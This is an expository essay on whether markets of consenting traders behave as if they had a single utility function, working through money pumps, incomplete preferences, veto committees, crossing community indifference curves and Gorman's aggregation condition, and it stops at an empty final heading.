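# Markets without a common utility function: when they can and cannot be exploited

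## Preferences, utility functions and exploitation

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, so that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher number. Economists use one to describe a consistent shopper, and decision theorists use one for consistent agents of any kind. A market consists of many such choosers with conflicting wants, and whether the market as a whole also has a utility function is a separate matter. It need not. A market can refuse every series of trades that would leave it strictly poorer, although no single utility function describes what it accepts. ("Accept" and "refuse" are shorthand: an outsider proposes an exchange, and the traders inside the market either take the other side of it between them or don't.)

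John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, came to the subject by asking what the utility function of the world's financial markets is. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, explains why one might expect them to have one. A family of results and near-results known as coherence arguments supports the idea that a system either chooses as if it maximised a utility function or can be exploited. Financial markets are famously hard to exploit, so by this reasoning they should have a utility function, and finding it should matter a good deal to anyone who wants to understand them.

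Wentworth first argued, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), that the argument fails for markets, because nobody can pump resources out of them even though they have no utility function. He later withdrew part of this, after Nate Soares persuaded him that traders would write contracts with each other until they had a common utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the withdrawal in a comment under the 2023 post. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a preference and what counts as a loss.

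### What a utility function requires

A preference is a comparison that belongs to somebody, as when Ann prefers tea to coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) allows that somebody to be a group, so we can ask about the preferences of a committee or a market. Strict preference and indifference are usually defined using the relation "at least as good as". Ann strictly prefers tea to coffee when tea is at least as good as coffee for her and coffee is not at least as good as tea. She is indifferent when each is at least as good as the other.

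Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, at least one is at least as good as the other. A diner who can rank any two dishes on the menu, ties allowed, has complete preferences over the menu. Someone has incomplete preferences if they can't say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and don't regard the two as equally bad either. Preferences are transitive when comparisons carry over from one pair to the next, so that if soup is at least as good as salad, and salad is at least as good as bread, then soup is at least as good as bread.

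Give the soup 3, the salad 2 and the bread 1, and the diner has a utility function. The numbers 30, 20 and 1 would do equally well, because only their order matters. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) state the exact condition: when the options are finite in number, or at least countable, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. (The Stanford entry has a slip here. It claims that some complete and transitive preferences lack a utility function even on a finite set.)

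The true exceptions need a continuum of options. Suppose a cook always prefers the option with the greater weight of peppers and considers mushrooms only to break ties. Each possible weight of peppers would need its own separate interval on the number line to fit all the possible weights of mushrooms, but the line has room for only countably many such intervals, fewer than the possible weights of peppers. Another set of slides, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Choice, Preference, and Utility*, gives this "lexicographic" ranking as the standard case without a utility function. It also gives continuity as the condition that rules out such cases. Continuity requires that if each option in one converging sequence is at least as good as the matching option in another, the same holds for their limits.

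If the set of options is finite, a chooser without a utility function must have incomplete or intransitive preferences. These two failures have very different consequences.

### A money pump in three steps

The classic case against circular preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each accepted, that leaves the chooser worse off than at the start. Johan Gustafsson opens his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job candidate in 1955 and a corrupt dean. The dean has three contracts on his desk:

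- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. He starts with A. The dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The candidate ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and nothing in his preferences prevents the dean from repeating the swaps.

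When the trades are bets, this kind of exploitation is called a Dutch book. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The Stanford entry traces the money-pump idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. It notes that the idea assumes the chooser can combine the goods with money and would pay some price above zero for every swap he likes, however much he has already paid.

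An obvious reply is that the candidate could think ahead. If he knows every offer the dean will make, he can see that he would accept the third and pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A and a $60 loss, while declining it would leave him with C and a $20 loss. He prefers C, so he declines. The pump fails because he has paid only once, for a contract he likes better than the one he started with.

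Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The dean now announces the following sequence, which ends as soon as the candidate says yes:

1. Keep A, but pay $20.
2. If you refuse that, take B for free.
3. If you refuse that too, take C for free. Otherwise you keep A for free.

Suppose the candidate reasons backwards from the third offer. He would take C then, because he prefers it to A. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20. He has already shown that he would pay $20 to have A instead of B, so he pays, even though refusing all three offers would have left him with A for free. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss, at least if he decides at each step by what is still on offer and cannot bind himself to a plan.

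### What inexploitability proves

Circular preferences expose a chooser to losses, and people often use coherence arguments to claim that anyone who avoids such losses must maximise expected utility, ranking gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reviews the theorems usually cited for this claim and concludes that none of them proves it. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that a chooser's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of the four, and the theorem does not involve exploitation. The complete class theorem is about strategies that sometimes do worse than some alternative and never do better, but it applies only to choosers whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Dutch book theorems constrain a person's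 probabilities, not their preferences.

A commenter under Thornley's post answered with a small theorem of his own, which shows how much follows from assuming that a chooser can't be exploited. Let p(x, y) be the amount the chooser would pay to move from situation x to situation y, negative if someone would have to pay him. Suppose he never pays a positive total over a round trip. Then whenever p(x, y) > 0 and p(y, z) > 0, p(z, x) must be negative. Otherwise, going from x to y to z and back to x, he would make two positive payments and a third that is at least zero.

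Thornley accepts the proof but objects that it rules out only circular preferences. As the commenter himself noted, the proof assumes completeness, because the function p assigns a price to every pair of situations and so leaves no pair unranked. Gustafsson argues, without relying on the circular pump, that a careful exploiter can also take money from choosers with incomplete preferences, but Thornley rejects the assumptions that argument needs.

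### Peppers and mushrooms

Loose discussions of rationality conflate three distinct properties. A chooser is *inexploitable* if the trades it accepts never leave it with less of something and no more of anything else. It *passes up a certain gain* if it refuses a set of offers that together would certainly have left it better off. The third property is whether it *has a utility function*.

A cook has 10 peppers and 10 mushrooms. One neighbour offers him 1 pepper for 1 mushroom, and he refuses. Another offers him 2 mushrooms for 1 pepper, and he refuses again. He still has 10 of each. If he had accepted both trades, he would have had 11 peppers and 9 mushrooms after the first, and 10 peppers and 11 mushrooms after the second, a sure gain of one mushroom. If he refuses every exchange and accepts only gifts, he cannot be exploited, but he passes up guaranteed gains.

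No utility function that assigns a fixed value to each pepper and each mushroom can describe the cook. His first refusal means that a pepper is worth at most one mushroom, and his second means that it is worth at least two. The same contradiction arises for any smooth utility function when the trades are small compared with what the cook owns.

When trades are large, someone with a utility function may refuse two offers that would together benefit her. Suppose a different cook has one pepper and one mushroom and scores her holdings by multiplying the two quantities, because her recipe needs both. Her score is 1. The first trade alone would leave her with two peppers and no mushrooms, and the second alone would leave her with three mushrooms and no peppers, so either would lower her score to 0. She refuses each one, though both together would raise her score to 2, because she doesn't know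 that the other offer is coming. So a pair of refusals is evidence that the chooser lacks a utility function only when she could see the offers together or when the trades were small.

A utility function that rises with every good does guarantee inexploitability, since no accepted trade lowers the number and a plain loss would. It also guarantees that the chooser takes certain gains, provided she knows what is on offer. The implications don't all run backwards:

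- The first cook, who refuses every exchange, is inexploitable and passes up certain gains.
- A cook who says yes to everything never passes up a gain, and his neighbours will soon have his kitchen.
- The lexicographic cook, for whom peppers always come first, is inexploitable and takes every certain gain. With continuous quantities he still has no utility function.

The lexicographic cook is a technical curiosity, ruled out by the continuity assumption. The cook who refuses every exchange matters more, because Wentworth originally claimed that markets resemble him in that they aren't exploited but may pass up available gains.

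### No preference is different from indifference

A utility function can't represent missing preferences by giving the same number to any two options the chooser doesn't rank, because that would treat "no preference" as indifference. One can test for indifference by improving one of the options very slightly. An indifferent chooser would then prefer the improved option, but a chooser who doesn't rank the two may still have no preference.

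Thornley's examples are two pots of money and a pair of treasures. Somebody who has no preference between one pot of $10 and another will prefer the first as soon as it holds $11. That is indifference: any improvement, however small, breaks the tie. Now let the choice be between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't choose between them may well be just as stuck when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley and Gustafsson call this a preferential gap. (Gustafsson runs the test in the other direction, by making one option slightly worse.)

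Equal numbers can't represent the gap. The album would have the same number as the egg and the same number as the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same number with or without the dollar, but the owner prefers to have the dollar. Wentworth and Lorell make the same argument with pizza toppings and conclude that no utility function can represent someone's preferences if they prefer B to A and rank neither against some third option C.

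A weaker kind of function still exists if there are finitely many options and the preferences don't run in a circle. It gives a higher number to whatever the chooser strictly prefers, but a higher number doesn't always mean the chooser prefers that option. For example, the egg can get 1 and the egg with a dollar 2, while the album can get 0 or 500, because the chooser has no preference between it and either of the others. The function therefore can't predict what happens when someone offers to swap the album for the egg.

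What happens depends on what the chooser does at a gap. Wentworth takes "no preference" to mean that the chooser keeps what he already has. An indifferent person would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free, but this chooser won't swap in either direction. This habit protects him, because if he swapped freely across the gap, he might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone.

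Reflection sometimes reveals a full ranking behind hesitation. But Wentworth argues that a committee whose members all hold vetoes has no such ranking to find, because its rules make it stay put however long anyone studies it. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone, and Gerasimou studied the problem in the laboratory in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021).

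### From one chooser to a market

An allocation specifies what each trader owns, and total holdings are the sum across all traders. Suppose Alice has 3 peppers and 1 mushroom, Bob has 1 pepper and 3 mushrooms, and each scores a basket by multiplying the two quantities. Both score 3. If one pepper trades for one mushroom, each can trade for any basket of four items, and the best such basket has two of each. So Alice wants to sell one pepper and Bob wants to buy one. They swap a pepper for a mushroom, and both score 4.

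This is a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone faces the same prices and picks the best basket they can afford, and demand equals supply. *General Equilibrium* (Levin, 2006) starts with the everyday version, in which buyers can usually find what they want and sellers are rarely left with large unsold stocks. The new allocation is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one trader better off without making another worse off. The old allocation wasn't, because the swap helped both traders. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare attribute the new allocation's efficiency to the common price. Because both traders face that price, they end up willing to exchange the goods at the same rate, so no further swap can benefit both.

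Arbitrage is a set of trades that gives an outsider a sure profit. If one stall sells mushrooms at 2 coins and the next stall buys them at 3, an outsider can earn a coin per mushroom by buying from the first and selling to the second. Neither stallholder has circular preferences, and both are content with their trades, but for each mushroom traded they together own one coin fewer and the same number of mushrooms. A market of consistent traders can therefore still be exploited if they don't trade with each other before the outsider steps in.

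Even when each trader has a complete ranking of their own baskets, the market may leave options unranked. An alternative to Alice and Bob's equilibrium gives Alice three of each good and Bob one of each. Both allocations use four peppers and four mushrooms, and both are Pareto efficient. If both traders must consent to a change, Bob would block a move from the equilibrium to the alternative, which would cut his score from 4 to 1, and Alice would block the move back, which would cut hers from 9 to 4. Bob would still block the first move if the alternative gave Alice an extra pepper. The pair therefore has a gap between the two allocations, as the owner of the egg does.

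## What a market accepts when every trader must consent

Bob's veto follows from a general rule about markets in which nobody can be forced to trade. When an outsider offers such a market some goods in exchange for others, the market accepts if its members can divide the result so that nobody is worse off than before and somebody is better off, and refuses otherwise. A trader vetoes a deal by declining to take part.

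A market can accept a trade that none of its members would take alone, because the members can share out the goods. Suppose Alice and Bob each own eight peppers and eight mushrooms, and each scores a basket by multiplying the two quantities, so both start at 64. An outsider offers 6 peppers for 4 mushrooms. If Alice took the whole trade, she would have 14 peppers and 4 mushrooms and score 56, so she refuses, and Bob refuses for the same reason. But if they take half each, both have 11 peppers and 6 mushrooms and score 66. Wentworth allows for this in *Why Subagents?*, where the traders may also trade with each other in response to an outside offer until everyone is content. The rule assumes that they find such an arrangement whenever one exists, which real traders may not always manage.

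### Why the market never trades in a circle

Trader i has utility function uᵢ, and W is the sum of all traders' utilities at a given allocation. The market accepts a trade only if no uᵢ falls and at least one rises, so every accepted trade raises W. A series of accepted trades therefore can't return the market to its starting allocation, because W would have to return to its starting value. Trades that the traders make among themselves obey the same rule, so the result still holds when the series includes them.

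The proof works even if Alice's utility can't be compared with Bob's. Multiplying Alice's utility by a thousand changes W, but W still rises with every accepted trade.

A market can reject a trade that raises W, so W is not the market's utility function. Bob blocked the unequal allocation even though it would have raised W from 8 to 10. W is what Wentworth calls a "weak" utility function, which is informative only where the chooser has a preference.

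The proof is also about allocations, but an outsider's profit depends on the market's total goods. Traders who start from an inefficient allocation can all gain while the market as a whole loses goods, as happened to the two mushroom stalls. This can't happen if they start from an efficient allocation. Suppose they ended with no more of any good in total, but somebody was better off and nobody was worse off. Then they could have made that improvement with their original goods, so the original allocation wasn't efficient.

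### Any chooser without circles resembles a committee

So a group whose members hold vetoes has preferences that are incomplete but never circular. Wentworth also makes the more surprising converse claim that, for any non-circular preferences over finitely many options, there is a committee of utility maximisers with vetoes that has those preferences.

In his example, a person chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. The person prefers either topping to plain cheese and both toppings to either one alone, but between pepperoni and mushroom keeps whichever they already have. If we draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza the person would swap it for, there is no path between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

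A committee of two does the same thing. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Each approves any change that doesn't lower their own utility:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A swap from cheese to anything else passes, and so does a swap from either single topping to both. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom fails because the pepperoni member drops from 1 to 0, and the reverse swap fails because the other member would be worse off.

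In general, if the arrows form no circles, we can write the options in a line so that every arrow points forward, usually in several ways. If no path connects two options, we can add an arrow between them in either direction without creating a circle, so each comes first in at least one line. We appoint one committee member for each line and let an option's position in the line be its utility for that member. A change that follows the arrows moves forward in every line, so every member approves it. Any other change moves backward in at least one line, so at least one member vetoes it. Finitely many options have finitely many lines, so the committee is finite.

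That committee is usually far bigger than necessary. The smallest number of members that can reproduce the preferences is called the preferences' order dimension. A chooser with a complete ranking needs one member. The pizza chooser needs two, because a single member's utility function would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom.

Adding olives as a third topping raises the number of members needed to three. There are then eight possible pizzas, and we assume the chooser will swap one for another only if he gets a new topping without losing any. He won't give up pepperoni alone for mushrooms and olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone strictly higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushrooms alone strictly above pepperoni and olives. The same member can't hold both rankings. She ranks mushrooms and olives at least as high as mushrooms alone, so she would have to rank pepperoni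 alone above pepperoni and olives. But she ranks pepperoni and olives at least as high as pepperoni alone, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to olives, so each topping requires a different member.

This result has three limits. First, Wentworth counts the chooser as preferring B to A whenever a path of arrows leads from A to B, directly or through other options. Someone who would swap cheese for pepperoni and pepperoni for both, but would refuse to swap cheese directly for both, has no circles in his preferences. Yet no committee matches him exactly, because its members would approve the direct swap. Second, with infinitely many options the order dimension can be infinite, though this is less of a worry for a market, whose traders already form a matching committee. Third, the result concerns only behaviour, so the pizza chooser may be a single undecided person, with no part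 of him that favours pepperoni.

### The same totals and a different answer

Wentworth uses committees to explain choices that depend on history. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. We can make these preferences consistent by splitting "New York" into two options, one for each way of getting there. An observer who sees only her location can't tell the two apart. Wentworth calls what distinguishes them hidden state. For a market, he argues, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders.

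Let a market own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice cares more about peppers, and Bob cares more about mushrooms:

- Alice's utility: (2/3) ln(peppers) + (1/3) ln(mushrooms)
- Bob's utility: (1/3) ln(peppers) + (2/3) ln(mushrooms)

A market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers it 30 peppers for 30 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, we can ignore Bob's few vegetables for the moment. The trade would leave her with 130 peppers and 70 mushrooms, changing her utility by (2/3) ln 1.3 + (1/3) ln 0.7, or about +0.056, so the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything instead, the same trade would change his utility by (1/3) ln 1.3 + (2/3) ln 0.7, or about −0.150, so the market refuses. It would accept the reverse trade, giving 30 peppers for 30 mushrooms, which would raise Bob's utility by about 0.056.

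Giving the poorer trader a share of the refused deal cannot make it acceptable to everyone if the deal has negative total value at market prices. At an efficient allocation where every trader holds both goods, all traders value the goods at the same rate. At prices matching that rate, any basket that a trader likes at least as much as her own costs at least as much. Summed over all traders, any totals that could satisfy everyone must therefore cost at least as much as the current totals. A deal with negative value would make the totals cost less, so at least one trader would be worse off however the members divided it. Chambers and Echenique (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, use this price test to rule out proposed changes when they have only records of what people bought.

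If Bob owns 99 mushrooms and about 96.1 peppers, and Alice owns 1 mushroom and 3.9 peppers, the allocation is efficient and a pepper is worth about 0.52 mushrooms. The outsider wants 30 mushrooms for 30 peppers, which are worth less than 16 mushrooms, so no way of sharing the trade would be acceptable to both Alice and Bob. If their positions are reversed, a pepper is worth about 1.94 mushrooms, and Alice can take the whole trade herself. If they are equally rich, the price is one for one, and the two won't agree to swap 30 for 30 in either direction.

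So the outsider could have guessed the difference from the price. Wealth is hidden here only from someone who looks at just the totals.

Soares's own example of hidden wealth doesn't isolate the effect of who owns the goods. It uses the same two utility functions, written in logarithms to base 10 and base 100. An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms, and the market accepts when Alice is rich and refuses when Bob is rich. But the market's total holdings also differ. It owns about 20,000 mushrooms in both cases, but about 30,000 peppers in the first and about 120,000 in the second. Someone with four times as many peppers may well want extra ones less. If Alice owned everything in both cases, she would accept in the first and refuse in the second, so a single utility function explains both answers.

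The example contains another mistake. At a price of 3 peppers per mushroom, Soares concludes that Alice should hold 1.5 peppers for each mushroom and Bob 6, but he has the two ratios the wrong way round. With the ratios corrected, the market refuses in both cases because the outsider is offering only 2.5 peppers for a mushroom that sells for 3. Neither mistake affects his conclusion, which the version with 100 of each supports.

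### Community indifference curves that cross

Economists had a way to draw this long before anyone discussed subagents. An indifference curve joins all the baskets of goods that one person likes equally. Economists who study trade and tariffs often draw such curves for a whole country, with total quantities on the axes. *Community Indifference Curves* (Shafer, 2018) traces the usual version to a 1942 paper on tariffs by Tibor Scitovsky.

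Take an allocation x, and consider every list of total quantities that the members could share out so that each is at least as well off as at x. Chambers and Echenique write this set as

S(x) = { Σ zᵢ : uᵢ(zᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ) for every trader i },

where zᵢ is the basket that trader i would receive. The lower edge of the set is Scitovsky's curve. It shows the smallest totals that would keep everybody as well off as they are now. Apart from ties, a market whose traders all hold vetoes accepts exactly those offers that put its new totals inside S(x).

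The set depends on x, so every allocation has a different curve, even when the totals don't change. If the market again starts with 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms and Alice owns nearly everything, the curve is nearly her own indifference curve. With 130 peppers, she would need about 59 mushrooms to be as well off as before. If Bob owned nearly everything instead, he would need about 88. With 70 peppers, Alice would need about 204 mushrooms and Bob about 120. The two curves cross at 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. The refused offer would have left the market with 130 peppers and 70 mushrooms, which is above Alice's curve and below Bob's.

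Indifference curves that belong to one utility function can't cross. If these two did belong to one, 130 peppers with 59 mushrooms and 130 peppers with 88 mushrooms would both be exactly as good as 100 of each. The 29 extra mushrooms would then make no difference, which can't be true for anyone who likes mushrooms.

Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, proved that community indifference curves in the ordinary sense do not generally exist, and then examined what Scitovsky's curves are. In the economist Pierre Lemieux's plain-language account of the proof on Econlib, society can be indifferent between two sets of total quantities only if the distribution of goods among individuals stays the same. Scitovsky's curves are still useful because, as Shafer explains, they sometimes let an economist reason as if a community had indifference curves, without choosing a formula that weighs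 one person's welfare against another's or making the restrictive assumptions about individual preferences under which a group would act like one person.

Scitovsky also found that the curves can make a popular test of economic policy contradict itself. The Kaldor criterion, named after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. The HET Website's *Tibor de Scitovsky, 1910-2002* describes his "reversal paradox", in which the criterion ranks one allocation above another and then, by further steps of the same kind, ranks the second above the first.

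The compensation criterion can approve both a policy and its reversal. Suppose a policy swaps 30 mushrooms for 30 peppers and also transfers almost all the property from Alice to Bob. Bob could compensate Alice by handing everything back. She would then have 130 peppers and 70 mushrooms, which she prefers to the 100 of each she started with, so the criterion approves the policy. If the policy were then reversed, Alice would have 100 of each again and could compensate Bob by giving him all of it. He prefers that to the 130 peppers and 70 mushrooms he had, so the criterion also approves the reversal.

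A market with vetoes avoids this cycle because the winners must actually compensate the losers. Alice would agree to the first change only if the property came back to her, and as its owner she would then decide whether to accept the next offer.

This protection disappears if wealth moves without the owner's consent. Suppose Alice is rich and the market has 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. An outsider offers her 30 peppers for 35 mushrooms, and she accepts because the trade raises her utility by about 0.03. The market now has 130 peppers and 65 mushrooms. A court then awards her property to Bob, who accepts the outsider's offer of 30 mushrooms for 30 peppers. This leaves the market with 100 peppers and 95 mushrooms, five mushrooms fewer than it started with, although the owner of the goods freely agreed to each trade. The no-circle proof fails here because Alice never approved the transfer,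 which lowered her utility. The proof does not cover markets in which taxes, theft or inheritance redistribute wealth between trades.

### How often would everyone agree?

Vetoes that make a market safe might also make its allocation very hard to change. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (Echenique and Pourbabaee, 2024) estimates how hard. Its traders share out income across d possible states of the world, such as a wet year and a dry year, though the mathematics also applies to d ordinary goods. They begin at an efficient allocation in which total income is 1 in every state. A random shock then changes these totals, with every change of length at most r equally likely, where length is the straight-line distance in d dimensions.

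Without transaction costs and with only two states, traders who barely mind risk can share out almost half of all possible shocks to everyone's benefit. Echenique and Pourbabaee then add a cost of renegotiating. A new deal must leave each trader better off even after it loses a fraction ε of its income in every state. When traders' preferences are convex, which here means that they dislike risk, the probability that such a deal exists is at most

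e^(−ε²d / 8r²).

For ε = 0.1, r = 1 and 4,000 states, roughly the number of stocks on the NASDAQ, the bound is about 0.67%. The bound does not depend on how strongly the traders dislike risk. If they are so risk-averse that each judges a deal only by its worst state, everyone can gain only if the total rises in every state. With d states, the probability of that is 1 in 2^d, even without transaction costs.

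The NASDAQ number is less striking than it looks. If all states have the same price, a shock has to raise average income by about 11% to meet the requirement. But a shock of length 1, spread over 4,000 states, can raise the average by at most 1.6%, so the probability in that case is zero. Echenique and Pourbabaee argue that ε need not shrink as the number of states grows, because it is a percentage of income, and a 5% return means the same thing in a market with many assets as in a market with few. That is reasonable if the cost of renegotiating is a fixed percentage of everything the traders own. Without such a cost, the price test still determines which small trades are accepted, and a market at an efficient allocation accepts roughly half of random small trades.

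### A price that rises and comes back

So far the traders have started out unequal. Wentworth's claim about financial markets is that different traders grow rich depending on the path the market takes, so the market ends up with different holdings even if prices end up the same. Soares had heard that examples which don't depend on initial inequality exist if utilities aren't logarithmic, but he hadn't constructed one. A simple example exists even with logarithmic utilities.

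Two traders each have wealth worth 100 coins, and a pepper costs 1 coin. One trader always keeps 90% of her wealth in peppers and the rest in coins, while the other always keeps 50% in each. These shares maximize the utilities 0.9 ln(peppers) + 0.1 ln(coins) and 0.5 ln(peppers) + 0.5 ln(coins), respectively. The price of a pepper rises to 4 coins, then returns to 1, and at each price the traders rebalance by trading with outsiders.

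| After rebalancing at | 90% trader | 50% trader | Share of the market's wealth in peppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 1 | 90 peppers, 10 coins (worth 100) | 50 peppers, 50 coins (worth 100) | 70% |
| Price 4 | 83.25 peppers, 37 coins (worth 370) | 31.25 peppers, 125 coins (worth 250) | 73.9% |
| Price 1 again | 108.2 peppers, 12.0 coins (worth 120.25) | 78.1 peppers, 78.1 coins (worth 156.25) | 67.4% |

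Both traders gain, because they sell some peppers at 4 and buy peppers at 1, while the outsiders do the reverse. The second trader gains more because rebalancing makes her trade more. In general, if a trader keeps a fraction w of her wealth in peppers, and the price goes from 1 to x and back, her wealth is multiplied by

1 + w(1 − w)(x − 1)²/x.

For x = 4 this gives 1.2025 when w is 0.9 and 1.5625 when w is 0.5. Someone who holds only peppers or only coins never rebalances and gains nothing.

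The price is back where it began, but the market now holds 67.4% of its wealth in peppers instead of 70%. That change alone proves little, because the market's goods are now worth 276.5 coins instead of 200, and a single shopper might also spend a smaller share on peppers as she gets richer.

We can rule out that explanation by changing how the market got rich. Suppose the price had never moved, and somebody had instead given the traders the same 76.5 coins, split equally. Each would have 138.25, and together they would hold about 193.6 peppers, compared with about 186.4 after the price round trip. The price and the total wealth are the same in both cases, so a single utility maximiser would have the same budget and would buy the same basket, unless she was indifferent between the two. The market buys different baskets because the round trip left more of the money with the trader who wants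 fewer peppers. An observer who knew only the price and the market's total wealth could not tell which history had occurred.

### Preferences over allocations

Soares doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but he replies that it describes the wrong options. He argues that even if each trader has preferences over peppers and mushrooms, the market need not have preferences over the totals. Its preferences are more naturally about who gets what. A market can reasonably treat "Alice gains 25,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms" differently from the same change for Bob, and it only seems to have a hidden state if we add their baskets together.

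He is right that this removes the dependence on history. The full allocation and the traders' utility functions determine which offers the market will accept, regardless of how the traders acquired their holdings. Splitting New York into two options removed the dependence on history in the traveller's case too.

Wentworth answers that the market's preferences over allocations are still incomplete. Suppose one offer would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Accepting both would have left Alice 2 peppers better off and Bob where he started, so the market passes up a certain gain, although it isn't exploited.

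In that example, unlike under the rule for sharing out offers, each offer fixes who pays and who receives, and the traders don't compensate each other. If they could, Bob might pay Alice a mushroom to accept the first offer. If they still refused it, a pepper would have to be worth at least 2 mushrooms at the market's own price. If they also refused the second offer, a pepper would have to be worth at most two-thirds of a mushroom. Both can't be true, so the traders will take at least one of the offers, provided that the trades are small compared with what they own and that they start from an efficient allocation, where they all value the goods at the same rate. A market that can share out its gains is therefore much less like the cook who refuses every exchange than Wentworth's example suggests.

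Compensation can't always win every trader's consent, however. No side payment will move Alice and Bob from two of each good apiece to the unequal allocation that Bob blocked. Alice would have to make up his loss, and because the equal allocation is efficient, she can't compensate him fully and still gain. The market stays at its current allocation unless the traders have bound themselves beforehand to do something else.

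## When a market does act like a single utility maximiser

When Wentworth denied in *Why Subagents?* that markets have a utility function, he added that economists call this "nonexistence of a representative agent". Some of his readers searched the economics literature for such a theorem and found none that they thought general enough. Part of the trouble is the phrase itself. A representative agent is a single imagined utility maximiser whose choices match those of the whole market, but economists have several kinds of match in mind:

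- A *demand representative* buys exactly what the market buys, at all prices and incomes.
- A *fitted representative* has a utility function that an economist has chosen to match one particular equilibrium.
- An *average person* has the same type of utility function as the traders themselves. If they all have a constant aversion to risk, for instance, so does she.

A fitted representative exists under fairly mild conditions, a demand representative exists only under strong ones, and an average person hardly ever exists. Wentworth's claim is about the demand representative, because it depends on the distribution of wealth.

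### When the distribution of income makes no difference

Alice spends two-thirds of her income on peppers and Bob spends one-third. If a coin passes from Alice to Bob, she spends two-thirds of a coin less on peppers and he spends a third of a coin more. The market's spending on peppers falls by a third of a coin, although prices and total income haven't changed. A demand representative's spending depends only on prices and total income, so it can't reproduce that fall.

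For her to exist whatever the distribution of income, no such transfer may ever change what the market buys. Everybody must therefore spend an extra coin in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, trace this condition back to Antonelli in 1886. William Gorman worked out in the 1950s what it implies about preferences. Let vᵢ(p, w) be the highest utility that trader i can reach at prices p with income w. On a suitable utility scale, Gorman's condition is

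vᵢ(p, w) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)w.

The term aᵢ may differ between traders, but b must be the same for all of them.

To see why this works, we need to get from utility back to purchases. Someone who buys 10 peppers is hurt as much by a price rise of a hundredth of a coin as by the loss of a tenth of a coin. So the quantity she buys equals the rate at which v falls as the price rises, divided by the extra utility she gets from another coin. For good k that gives

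xᵢₖ = −(∂aᵢ/∂pₖ + w ∂b/∂pₖ) / b.

The number b(p) that multiplies income w is the same for every trader, so the traders' combined purchases depend on their incomes only through the total, W. The market therefore buys what one consumer with utility Σaᵢ(p) + b(p)W would buy.

The traders can still have different tastes. Suppose every good costs 1 coin. Alice now always buys 10 peppers first, Bob always buys 10 mushrooms first, and each splits the rest of their money equally between the two goods. With 50 coins each, Alice buys 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob buys 20 peppers and 30 mushrooms. If Alice gives Bob 20 of her coins before they shop, she buys 20 peppers and 10 mushrooms, and he buys 30 peppers and 40 mushrooms. Together they buy 50 of each good in both cases.

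This fails if Alice can't afford her first 10 peppers. For the condition to hold at every income down to zero, nobody can have such a minimum, and everyone must divide their income between goods in the same proportions. The main alternative is that everyone spends each extra coin on the same good, and can hold a negative amount of it when they are poor.

Gorman's condition gives Wentworth most of what he needs. When it fails, some transfer of income between buyers changes what the market buys, even though prices and total income stay the same. A single utility maximiser wouldn't change its purchases in that case, unless it was indifferent between the options. Chiappori and Ekeland report that surveys of household spending contradict both parts of the condition, because people spend extra income differently as they get richer and differently from each other. Cherchye, Crawford and De Rock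 tested the condition on a panel of Spanish households and found strong evidence that even a limited set of representative agents would not be enough.

Economists have tried to loosen the condition by letting market demand depend on some measure of inequality as well. In one widely used model, the share of income that a household spends on each good changes in proportion to the logarithm of its income. If all households have the same preferences of this kind, the market divides its spending as one household would with income ỹ, where

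ln ỹ = Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Two households with 100 coins each act like one household with 100. If one has 50 and the other 150, they act like a household with ỹ of about 114, because the richer household does more of the spending. This allows more realistic shopping habits, but Chiappori and Ekeland point out that it still requires people to have very similar preferences.

### Fixed shares and scale-free tastes

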